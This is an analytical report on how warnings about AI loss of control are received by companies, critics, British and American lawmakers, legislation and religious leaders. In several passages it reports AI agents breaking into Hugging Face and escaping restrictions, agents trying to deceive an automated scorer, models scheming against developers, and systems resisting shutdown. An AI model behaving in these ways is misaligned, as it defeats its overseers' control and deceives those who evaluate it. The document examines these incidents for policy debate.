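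Amodei also writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue for its mission, and would stop building AI if it came to believe this could not be done safely. Anthropic itself would judge whether that condition was met, which weakens the promise. OpenAI made a more visible sacrifice on 12 September, when Altman said it would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. But companies postpone share sales for many reasons, and OpenAI can still sell shares later. Bengio complained in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* on 23 September that the companies admit to catastrophic risks, offer no convincing technical solution, and then say they are locked in a race.

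### Critics who share the fear

In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), published two weeks later on 8 October, Yoshua Bengio addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. He admitted that for years he had played down his colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm, which he called motivated reasoning.

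His confession bears on the hype objection, which assumes that people profit from believing AI is dangerous. Someone who enjoys a paid job at an AI company will find it more comfortable to believe that the dangers are remote and that others will deal with them. An employee who says otherwise is speaking against that interest. Bengio also has an interest, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI and might well recruit people who follow his advice. Hubinger's reply was persuasive because he still worked at Anthropic. If everyone who shares his fears takes Bengio's advice and resigns, the public will hear less from people who know what is happening inside AI companies.

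In November, the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 extinction statement, publicly criticised one of that statement's best-known signatories. *The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that the company says could escape human control, of weakening its safety pledges and of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the center's specific charges include the company's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. The lobbying charge, if accurate, is the most damaging, because such bills are the kind of rule that would end the prisoner's dilemma.

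Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, counted about 430 signatures on *The MisAnthropic Statement* by the following evening. The signatories include people who rarely agree, such as Nate Soares, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Both could sign because the statement attributes the warning about losing control to Anthropic without endorsing it. A signatory had only to agree that the company's conduct does not match its words. This range of signatories is therefore good evidence that distrust of Anthropic extends beyond one faction, but it doesn't show whether AI is likely to cause extinction. Some signatories also have commercial reasons to dislike Anthropic. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which depends on open models, and Igor Babuschkin runs an AI company.

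The statement's introduction acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but singles out Anthropic because it alone sells itself as the safe company. That is a fair reason to hold Anthropic to a higher standard, but executives at other companies might conclude from the episode that it is safer to say nothing about the danger.

### When the warning comes too early

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a program that wrote passable paragraphs, because it feared people would use it to produce spam and fake news. It released the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This is probably the clearest case of a company overstating the danger of a particular model. But the company was worried about misuse, and nobody there had suggested that GPT-2 might escape.

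In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Amodei now writes that slowing down "made little sense back then", because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying them for misalignment to doing human psychology on bacteria. The letter's supporters could answer that they wanted the pause for writing rules as well as for research, and that governments would have been better prepared for 2026 if they had used the time.

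Often no one can tell afterwards whether an alarm was false. Anthropic has restricted a less protected version of its model Mythos 5.1 to a small number of American organisations. If nobody ever uses that version for a serious attack, the restriction may have worked, or the danger may always have been small. Companies can also be too reassuring. In July Anthropic described its own break-ins as mainly operational failures. In September it still blamed faulty test setups but gave more weight to its models' recklessness.

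Nobody knows whether premature warnings have damaged anyone's credibility. They did not prevent Coxon from reaching a far larger audience than his predecessors, but people may have shared his post without remembering GPT-2 or the 2023 letter. Listeners can better judge forecasts that can be checked soon. Amodei's 6 to 12 months end in September 2027. He said only that a swarm "could be capable" of taking over the internet by then, so the absence of a takeover would not strictly refute him, but tests of what agents can do by that date will show whether he was close. Hubinger's estimate is much harder to check, because even someone who put the risk at 11% would expect humanity to still be here in 2036.

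### Whom do people trust about AI?

Surveys about AI mostly measure what people fear, and seldom whom they would believe. The polls behind Lichtenberg's explanation are about data centres, so they show that the industry is unpopular, but not whether that makes people doubt or believe an executive's warning. AP-NORC asked people in its September poll which party they trusted on AI, and the most common answer was "neither". None of these polls compares how much people trust scientists, executives, clergy and officials.

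Two of the message tests offer some evidence on who is believed, though neither compared the same words from different speakers. In the Engagious focus groups, warnings from company leaders left conservatives unmoved. In the AI Impacts polls, an appeal to expert opinion did worst at raising people's estimates of the risk, though its wording may be the reason.

Officials are not always independent of AI companies, because some move between government and industry. Matt Clifford, who wrote the British government's plan for AI, announced in September that he would step down as chair of a state research agency after taking a full-time job at Anthropic. MPs had criticised the potential conflict of interest, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. Clergy have no shares in AI companies, but they also have little technical knowledge, so a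 congregation that trusts its bishop on AI is relying on the advisers he chooses.

Researchers could settle much of this with an experiment. They would attribute the same short warning at random to a researcher who has resigned, a chief executive, a bishop or a government scientist, and ask readers how likely they think it is to be true. They would need about 1,560 readers for each speaker, or roughly 6,250 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five percentage points. If they also told half of the readers what the speaker had lost by giving the warning, they could test whether Coxon's lost shares made him more believable.

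## What happens when lawmakers are briefed on loss of control?

A British MP usually has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and a member of the House of Lords may have none. Such an office probably has nobody with time to look into a warning that AI could escape human control. ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has designed a campaign for lawmakers with this little time. Since late 2024 its staff have been asking British parliamentarians for 45 minutes each, explaining the danger, and inviting them to sign a public statement.

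In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), Leticia García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's briefings of lawmakers, estimates that 80 to 85% of parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of programs like ChatGPT. By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to their staff alone. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that 42% of these were with MPs, 35% with peers and 22% with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it started, so its staff emailed widely, wrote again when nobody answered, and asked the people they met to suggest colleagues.

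### Forty-five minutes

García Martínez advises against opening with "AI poses an extinction risk", because the listener will ask how, and she thinks a policy adviser lacks the standing to answer convincingly. Instead, she hands parliamentarians the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, with its list of signatories, and explains who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are. As they read the names, some remark that even Bill Gates signed it. She then tells them that she, too, had wondered what was worrying these people, and moves on to the technical explanation.

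García Martínez tells lawmakers that AI is "grown, not built". Parliamentarians were very surprised to hear that when a system deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer programmed it to. She also describes an Apollo Research experiment in which models schemed against their developers, and quotes Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, who said in 2025 that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". To show that voters care, she brings press cuttings and a YouGov poll carried out with ControlAI, in which 87% of Britons wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release.

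Opening with the famous signatories of the 2023 statement gets the listener's attention, but the statement supports the rest of the briefing less than it seems to, because it didn't specify how AI might cause a catastrophe. A peer who reads the names and then hears about loss of control may well conclude that every signatory had loss of control in mind.

García Martínez also compares AI with other dangerous industries. A builder must show that a bridge can carry several times its expected load, and a drug company must run trials, so she asks why AI should be different. She acknowledges that an opponent could reject the comparison. Engineers know how to calculate the load on a bridge, but nobody has an agreed test of whether a much more capable AI system will obey. Until someone devises one, requiring developers to prove their most powerful systems safe could amount to a ban. ControlAI would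 welcome a ban, but a parliamentarian who agrees that AI should be "like bridges" may not realise that he could be supporting one.

Some listeners suspect that executives talk up the danger to attract investment. García Martínez answers that Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some company employees gave up valuable shares to do the same. Others are unimpressed by AI. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" A parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop a dangerous project. She suggests asking such people whether boards always work. Others despair because governments have failed even to get videos of suicides off the internet. She replies that this is why they must act before a technology is released. That is a good reason to act early, but it does not show that governments that struggled with social media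 will manage AI any better.

One parliamentarian interrupted a briefer halfway through to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" The briefer now mentions possible next steps much earlier in her briefings, broadly in line with research on health campaigns.

### What a signature commits anyone to

ControlAI's statement reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and chief executives have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It praises specialised AI but says superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and asks the UK to deliver "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Labour made that promise in its 2024 manifesto, so MPs who sign are asking the government to do what it was elected to do, and signing also lets opposition MPs point out the government's failure to keep its promise.

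When ControlAI showed the text to some staffers and MPs, they predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". But by May 2025 one in three of the lawmakers ControlAI had met supported the statement, and a year later it had 125 signatories. This is compatible with the message tests in which extinction did worst, because those tests gave people only a few sentences and compared extinction with other harms, such as lost jobs. Most parliamentarians had a long conversation and saw a list of eminent names first. ControlAI also had no version without the word, so a milder statement might have attracted more signatures.

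ControlAI now asks for more than the signatories of its statement agreed to. García Martínez writes that as parliamentarians came to understand the issue, her conversations with them turned to prohibiting superintelligence. Some have said publicly that they want a prohibition. In a Lords debate on 29 January 2026, a speaker urged the government to consider a moratorium and an international agreement, according to the transcript published by Westminster Brief. But the statement mentions neither, and it is a misuse to cite it as evidence that 125 parliamentarians favour a ban.

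### Would it have happened anyway?

Andrea (2026), of ControlAI, credits the group's campaign with two Lords debates on superintelligence and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. The Canadian witnesses Andrea names include two people from ControlAI, one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and two from the Future of Life Institute. All three groups campaign against superintelligence. So ControlAI can get legislators to listen to its case, but hearings with witnesses like these are a poor test of that case.

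The closest thing to an outside assessment is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author. They disclose that they belong to a group that some of ControlAI's staff founded and that works with ControlAI. They compared ControlAI's campaign with eight others in Britain and ranked it at or near the top for speed of recruitment. However, the result depends on which signatories are counted. Of the 125, 32 sit in the devolved legislatures and 93 at Westminster. Those 93 are split almost equally between the two Houses, so only about 46 are MPs. The table shows annual rates calculated from the post's figures for ControlAI and three of the other campaigns.

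| Campaign | Aim | Signatories | All signatories per year | MPs per year | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | binding AI regulation | 125 in 16 months | 94 | about 35 | about 3 |
| Zero Hour | a climate and nature bill | 246 in 5.5 years | 45 | 35 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge | an EU referendum | 87 in 12 months | 87 | 87 | 3–5 |
| The Big Ask | a climate change law | 412 in 3.5 years | 118 | 118 | 10–20 |

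MPs matter most, because the Lords can usually only delay a bill. Counting only MPs, ControlAI recruited no faster than Zero Hour and much more slowly than the other two campaigns. The comparison is a little unfair to ControlAI, because the other campaigns started with well-known subjects. Polls showed 61% of the public in favour of an EU referendum before the People's Pledge began, and Parliament had already declared a climate emergency when Zero Hour launched. When ControlAI started, according to lgonza, only one sitting legislator in the world had signed a statement on extinction from AI.

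These rates can't be used to tell what parliamentarians would have done without a briefing. García Martínez mentions other influences, including the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development. The share of lawmakers who signed after a meeting rose from a third to about half within a year, perhaps because the pitch improved. But she also says that recruitment became easier after the first 40 to 50 supporters, as MPs saw colleagues they trusted getting involved. If so, later signatures reflect less independent judgement than earlier ones. People who accept an invitation to discuss the dangers of AI are also likely to be more open to the argument than those who ignore the invitation.

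ControlAI wrote to as many lawmakers as it could, which was sensible for a campaign but left no comparison group. If it had first written to a randomly chosen half of MPs, anyone could now compare what the two halves went on to say in debates.

### The shutdown clause

On 18 March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, tabled an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI had helped draft the amendment, which Sobel (2026) titled *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* and Computer Weekly called a "kill switch". Seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one member of Plaid Cymru and one independent backed it.

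It would have allowed regulations giving a minister the power to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running there, in an emergency. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- something had compromised the security or operation of an important computer network
- an AI system had caused or contributed to this
- the result was reasonably likely to contribute to large-scale disruption of essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life

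Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. After giving an order, the minister would have had seven days to explain it to Parliament.

Someone who considers superintelligence a fantasy could support all of this. The emergency could start with a human attacker, because the clause covers AI that acts through "autonomous or non-autonomous means". lgonza correctly calls the amendment the first proposed British legislation to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national security, but superintelligent AI appears only at the end, in a list of subjects for a government report every six months.

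MPs debated the bill on 16 June. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists the three amendments they voted on, and Sobel's is not among them. They rejected all three, by margins of 84 to 178 votes, and then passed the bill without a vote. So the MPs who signed ControlAI's statement have never had to choose between the statement and their party's instructions on Sobel's amendment. The statement probably helped the amendment gain sponsors, since John McDonnell of Labour and Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative, signed the statement and sponsored the amendment, though they may have been willing to sponsor it anyway.

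Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, revived the clause in the Lords. The version in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), dated 14 August, covers any AI system "operating from data centres". Sobel's covered only AI systems available to large numbers of people or to providers of essential services. It would have left out the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, because they were still in internal testing. The new version also adds prison terms of up to two years for operators and AI companies that fail to prepare for a shutdown order.

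Even the wider version would have done little in July, because the break-in did not threaten a catastrophe and a British minister cannot switch off a data centre in another country. Clement-Jones also could not force a vote at that stage, because peers do not vote in Grand Committee. They mostly use the committee to get ministers to explain themselves.

### The government brings its own

In May 2026 Iqbal Mohamed, one of the clause's sponsors, asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were enough, given the warnings of existential risk. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that regulations already applied to AI where people use it, and that the government had taken new powers over chatbots (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2026). By September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security, according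 to Howse's *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (2026). The Cabinet Office announced a set of measures on 12 October in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

A week later the government tabled its own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a way to stop AI security incidents from recurring, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a new government clause more broadly, as one that would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their models, and impose sanctions if they refused.

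Smith accepts that the risks are real but objects that ministers introduced the clause at the last substantive stage, probably leaving only one day, 26 October, for proper scrutiny. She also worries that if new rules slow the release of models in Britain, its cyber defenders will have to wait for them too. Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own, and she cites research finding that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States.

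ControlAI's most likely contribution to the government's change of mind was indirect. By the time OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and made the subject urgent, dozens of MPs had already heard the argument and a draft clause existed. The break-in happened between May and October, when company insiders also warned of extinction and Andy Burnham became prime minister. His new government faced public calls to go much further, such as The House's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*. Any of these might have been enough to change the government's mind. The campaign also had little direct contact with the people who made the decision. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

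### Washington is a different room

ControlAI has also tried its method in the United States, where the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress and the staff of more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months. Nine in ten first briefings in Britain were with the legislator in person, but an advocate in Washington more often meets an aide. Akash Wasil, for example, held some 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023. The member then hears the warning only if the aide chooses to pass it on, and hears it in the aide's words.

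Knowledge in Congress was patchy too. García Martínez quotes an American advocate, writing as Mass_Driver, who found in December 2024 that at least five offices were surprised to learn that whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. The same advocate counted 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024. That figure overstates the opposition to AI safety laws, because Amazon's 126 lobbyists, for example, also work on issues such as warehouses and taxes. Still, a congressional office is likely to hear from the companies far more often than from groups like ControlAI.

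The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 briefing booklet gave policymakers several views of AI and questions to ask, whereas ControlAI presents one view and asks for a signature. Signatures are easy to count, but nobody knows how many aides have asked witnesses better questions because of the booklet. Published evidence on briefing lawmakers will therefore tend to favour organisations that ask for something countable.

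### Writing loss of control into law

Lawmakers who impose duties on developers have to define which events count as "loss of control", a term campaigners can leave vague. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only harm that occurs in one of a few listed ways, including when a model evades the control of its developer or user.

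Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. Loss of control qualifies if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also qualifies, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in, the best-known example of AI agents escaping their restrictions, injured nobody. The agents did try to deceive an automated scorer, but this was during a hacking test, so OpenAI's lawyers could plausibly have argued that the law didn't require the company to report the break-in.

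The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers loss of control even if no one is injured. Companies choose whether to sign it, and those that do can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess four risks in every model with "systemic risk", including the risk that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut it down. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses systemic risk. It gave the European Commission power to enforce the Act's underlying duties from August 2026.

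Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems. It defines loss of control more broadly than California's drafters did, including any system that behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, that covers a chatbot that answers in English when asked for French. Serious warnings could therefore be buried under trivial ones, whereas California's drafters risked missing some. Thresholds based on computing power are also weak because a developer that learns to train models more efficiently can build an equally capable one below the threshold.

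### Why doubters will vote for a report

In February 2026, five months before the attack on Hugging Face, the Conservative technology spokesman Ben Spencer proposed a small amendment to the British bill. According to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026), he wanted reports of cyber incidents to state whether a machine-learning system had failed in a way that was new to the sector, even if the damage was prevented. His amendment did not mention superintelligence, and neither did another, which would have required technical information about AI incidents to be sent to the AI Security Institute within 72 hours, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

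Such proposals appeal to people who disagree about extinction because each side can expect to gain from them, whereas a ban on superintelligence offers a sceptic no benefit to offset its drawbacks. A hospital manager wants to know why an AI scheduling system failed, whatever she thinks about extinction. A sceptic expects the incident reports to be mundane and to support his view, while a worried colleague expects them to reveal a pattern before it is too late. Reporting also requires little extra work, since the British bill already requires many organisations to report cyber incidents and Spencer was adding one line to the form. Compulsory testing is more of a burden because it can delay a product, which is part of Smith's complaint, but it also produces evidence that both sides can use.

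This agreement is fragile when nothing has yet gone wrong. Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, proposed that the bill should define an incident as an event "likely to have" an adverse effect rather than one "capable of having" it. She also wanted to drop events at data centres that "could have had" a significant impact but did not. Her changes would spare companies much paperwork, but they might also exclude events like the early warning signs at OpenAI in May 2026. People who fear loss of control consider reports of such events the most valuable, while people who doubt the danger see them as the obvious ones to cut.

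## How have religious leaders taken up the warning?

Religious leaders can reach many people who never follow a parliamentary debate. About 84% of the world's population follows a traditional religion, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures*, a web page on the campaign group's work with faith communities. Since January 2025, Catholic, evangelical and Jewish leaders have put their names to texts that mention losing control of AI. They usually give the subject a few sentences among longer passages on human dignity, work, war and idolatry. The danger described in those sentences may not be the one researchers fear.

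### The Vatican comes closer to the warning

In January 2025, under Pope Francis, two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence written mainly for parents, teachers, pastors and bishops. They discuss existential risk in the pages on war. They reason that it is "a small step" from machines that can kill autonomously with precision to machines capable of large-scale destruction, and that some researchers therefore fear for the survival of entire regions or of humanity. They call for "serious attention" to this danger, but in the next paragraph they describe such risks as "theoretical" and say that malicious people misusing AI is a more pressing concern.

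The researchers' main argument does not depend on weapons, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any. A bishop who learned about existential risk only from *Antiqua et Nova* might conclude that a ban on autonomous weapons would deal with the risk.

Francis's successor, Leo XIV, made AI the subject of his first encyclical, a letter of authoritative papal teaching. He signed *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity") on 15 May 2026, 135 years after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, which dealt with factory workers in the Industrial Revolution. The new encyclical is 82 pages long, according to *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, from the US bishops' conference (USCCB).

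In *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), Leo XIV explained that he chose the strong word "disarm" to attract attention. He wants people to free AI from ways of thinking that make it "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". He had heard troubling reports of autonomous weapons "practically beyond any human reach to govern them effectively", and of algorithms that use prejudiced data to keep people from healthcare, jobs and security. Only the weapons come close to loss of control, and people still decided to build them. Leo does not mention superintelligence or extinction in the address. He was mostly talking about people who use AI against others, though readers who see only the headline may think he meant disarming a hostile machine.

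Pope Leo went further in the encyclical, which calls for robust regulation and a slowdown of AI, according to Winfield's Associated Press story, *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not ‘fake news’*. A slowdown would give safety researchers more time to work and workers more time to adapt, so the request alone doesn't show which danger Leo had most in mind.

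Over the summer, Pope Leo XIV spoke repeatedly of domination. On 21 August, a month after OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own, he addressed a network of Catholic legislators whose theme was "Human Dignity and Artificial Intelligence: Challenges, Chances and Control". In *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting* (2026), he called this one of the defining questions of the age. According to *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'* (Gioino, 2026), he warned that algorithms were creating a new form of domination, that AI could become a tool of "economic colonialism" and that it threatened the family. The warning about colonialism concerns AI that does what its owners want, which is nearly the opposite of AI that escapes their control.

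Pope Leo made the clearest papal statement about extinction on 28 September, on the flight home from France. A reporter asked what the United States and China especially should do to keep AI from posing catastrophic risks. Leo replied that the experts' concerns were not "fake news", an apparent rebuke to President Trump, who had called such fears a hoax. The Straits Times' *Pope Leo says concerns about AI doom are not 'fake news'* (2026) quotes him as urging the world to ensure that AI does not reach a point "where it could destroy humanity". He also denied being in "panic mode", saying, "I sleep at night." In May he had quoted St Paul's advice to stay awake, which was a call for vigilance.

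An answer to a reporter has much less standing in the Catholic Church than an encyclical. Leo was also passing on the experts' concern, so his agreement gives Catholics who have already heard the experts no new evidence. He denied that people were raising the alarm for financial or other gain, but he is no better placed than other outsiders to know what executives privately believe. He added a moral judgement, that it is irresponsible to close one's eyes and say it will never happen, and even someone who considers extinction very unlikely could agree with that.

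Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan monk who advises the Vatican on AI, goes further than Leo did on the plane. In *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, he argues that nobody should develop superintelligence without clear public consent and a broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely and keep it under control. He finds the prospect of uncontrollable systems "morally unacceptable" and wants binding international treaties. Despite its title, this is an opinion article and does not bind Catholics. Most of it covers other matters, including lethal decisions, mass surveillance, the treatment of data workers and the energy that AI consumes.

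### "We must win"

American evangelicals approached the subject from a different political position. On 21 May 2025 the Reverends Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez sent President Trump an open letter. Perrigo notes in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* that Rodriguez spoke at Trump's first inauguration and Moore served on an evangelical board during his first campaign. Fox News counted 18 pastors and faith leaders behind the letter, including Doug Clay, who leads the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination. The online list later grew to about 30 names, among them a retired English vicar and a man who describes himself only as "Christian and father", so it is a poor guide to what American churches think.

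The letter appears in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025). Its signatories want AI to accelerate "responsibly", and they want the United States to win the AI race because "There is no alternative." They want the country to move quickly on tools for medicine and other practical uses, but they don't think winning justifies building "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". The signatories are describing what researchers mean by loss of control, and they do so more directly than the Vatican had four months earlier.

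Perrigo writes that Trump had embraced the idea of a race with China to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task better than a human expert. The signatories want to win the race but would prefer that nobody reach AGI, its usual goal, and these aims are difficult to reconcile. They can avoid the contradiction by redefining victory as having the best medical and practical tools, but they don't say what the United States should do if China builds AGI anyway. A president could grant their actual request without stopping any training runs, because they ask for a council, including people of faith and ethicists, to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do.

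The signatories also claim that virtually all religious traditions warn against a world where work is no longer necessary. Their own scripture is less clear, because in Genesis God gives Adam a garden to tend before the Fall and makes toil painful as a punishment afterwards. A Christian could welcome a machine that removes the painful toil and still want work to do.

Five months later Moore signed a firmer text, which Christian and Jewish leaders issued in Rome on 23 October 2025 at a summit hosted by the American Security Foundation. According to Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*, the other signatories included Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, and Rabbi David Bashevkin. The signatories drew a "collective moral red line" against developing superintelligence "until we agree it is safe, controllable,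 and desired by the broader public". They did not explain who "we" are or how to measure what the public wants. The demand they put "above all" others was that people refuse to idolise or worship AI.

Kristine Torjesen, who signed as president of the faith and science organisation BioLogos, gave her reasons in a separate article. Christian Daily reports that she worries about biased answers, facial recognition used against minorities, and autonomous warfare, none of which requires superintelligence. As with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, a signature does not show which argument persuaded the signer.

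| Text or remarks | On losing control | Other main concerns | What the leaders want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vatican, January 2025 | weapons might come to threaten humanity | misuse, truth, privacy, idolatry | a ban on using lethal autonomous weapons |
| Evangelical letter, May 2025 | no smarter-than-human machines that nobody can control | American leadership, work | an advisory council |
| Christian and Jewish statement, October 2025 | no superintelligence until it is safe and wanted | idolatry, bias, children | independent evaluation and a red line |
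| Leo XIV, May 2026 address | weapons almost beyond human reach | domination, exclusion, the poor | moral discernment and public control |
| Leo XIV, September 2026 remarks | AI must not become able to destroy humanity | executives who oppose limits | talks among political, industry and social leaders |

### Outside Rome and Washington

The Future of Life Institute has published essays by Muslim, Hindu, Buddhist and Jewish thinkers that approach control in other ways. An Islamic perspective from September 2024 describes a good future as one in which individuals and communities can still refuse AI in their infrastructure, products and institutions. That option would guard against passive loss of control, in which people gradually hand over decisions. A Buddhist essay from January 2025 warns against a future of nearly effortless satisfaction and recommends cultivating freedom of attention.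 On that view, people could lose control of themselves even if the machines worked perfectly. The Hindu essay is more hopeful and looks to AI for human welfare, sustainability and spiritual growth.

A campaign group invited these individuals to write, and none of them speaks for a whole religion. David Zvi Kalman's September 2024 essay on Jewish thought comes with the caution that it is not yet clear how the major religions differ on AI.

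Religious bodies in Africa have acted together. In November 2024, leaders from the Christian Council of Nigeria and Jama'atu Nasril Islam, a Muslim organisation, met in Abuja and agreed that religious leaders should take the lead in guiding their country's direction on AI, through education and governance. In July 2025, the All Africa Conference of Churches brought 25 bishops and archbishops to Nairobi, where they discussed how the race to AGI would affect African culture and society. The continent's Catholic bishops passed on Pope Leo's encyclical in SECAM's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) and used his words "Let's not fear Artificial Intelligence" as the headline.

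A warning about losing control of AI may sound strange to a Kenyan bishop. Most of the world's AI supercomputing power is in the United States and China, so he could reasonably ask when his people had any control to lose. Pope Leo's phrase "economic colonialism" describes that concern better than an account of misaligned goals does. But if an AI system escaped its developers in California, Kenyans would be exposed to it too, and would have less say over the response.

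### What happens to the argument in translation

Christian writers usually treat control of AI as a matter of stewardship. In Genesis, God puts people in a garden to "till" it and "keep" it, which the Vatican takes to mean that people should use their intelligence to care for the world according to God's plan. A steward looks after something that belongs to someone else and must answer for it, so he neglects his duty if he hands the work to a machine he cannot direct, even if the machine does it well.

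The researchers' warning depends on what an AI system might do, so a sceptic can ask how likely that is. Benanti condemns both uncontrollable systems and the delegation of too many critical decisions, and his objection would stand even if no catastrophe followed. A church can therefore oppose giving up control without settling a technical dispute, but its opposition is not evidence that a catastrophe is likely.

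Stewardship also leads to conclusions that many AI researchers would not accept. Suppose a company proved that its superintelligence was safe, and voters wanted it to run their health service. That would satisfy the conditions in the Rome statement. But the signatories also believe that AI can serve humanity only by "remaining a tool", and Benanti insists that it must never become a master. They would have to decide whether they opposed such a system permanently or only until those conditions were met. Researchers who want superintelligence as soon as it can be controlled are their allies only until that happens.

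Calling superintelligence an idol creates a different problem, because a congregation may conclude that it is harmless to anyone who doesn't worship it. The Vatican warns that AI may be more seductive than older idols because it can speak, or at least seems to, and that people who treat it as something greater than themselves become enslaved to their own work. This warning fits the quasi-religious mood in parts of the industry. Perrigo recalls that Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, encouraged colleagues to chant "feel the AGI". But the psalm that the Vatican quotes mocks idols because they cannot see, hear or speak. Idol worshippers mistakenly credit a powerless object with power, whereas the researchers fear that people will underestimate what a machine can do.

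The Tower of Babel, which people in Genesis start building to reach heaven and make a name for themselves, is a better picture of ambition. But its builders lose the ability to understand one another, and the tower itself never harms them. When Leo XIV presented the encyclical, he compared AI to a construction site and told the more encouraging story of Nehemiah, who gathered discouraged people to rebuild the ruined walls of Jerusalem. That story supports careful building, so it would not suit a preacher who wanted work on superintelligence to stop.

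Technical warnings usually don't address what people would be worth if machines became more intelligent than them, and this is the question on which religious teaching is most helpful. Leo said that a person is always more than her output, her "cognitive performance" or the data about her. If human worth comes from God, a more intelligent machine doesn't reduce it. This ought to make superintelligence easier to discuss. Someone who thinks that people matter because they are the most intelligent beings on Earth has a motive to deny that a machine could overtake them, but a religious believer does not have that motive.

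Some religious writing on AI stresses how it differs from people. The Vatican describes AI as confined to a "logical-mathematical framework", and Benanti distinguishes the "divine spark" in people from probabilistic computation. One reader commented beneath his article that even if people have souls and AI does not, nobody knows what souls do, so their absence sets no limit on what AI might become able to do. The reader is right, since OpenAI's agents found previously unknown security flaws whether or not they have souls. Benanti's case for caution does not need the divine spark, because his demand for scientific consensus and public consent does not depend on it. The Vatican's admission that AI's future capabilities are "unpredictable" is a safer basis for caution.

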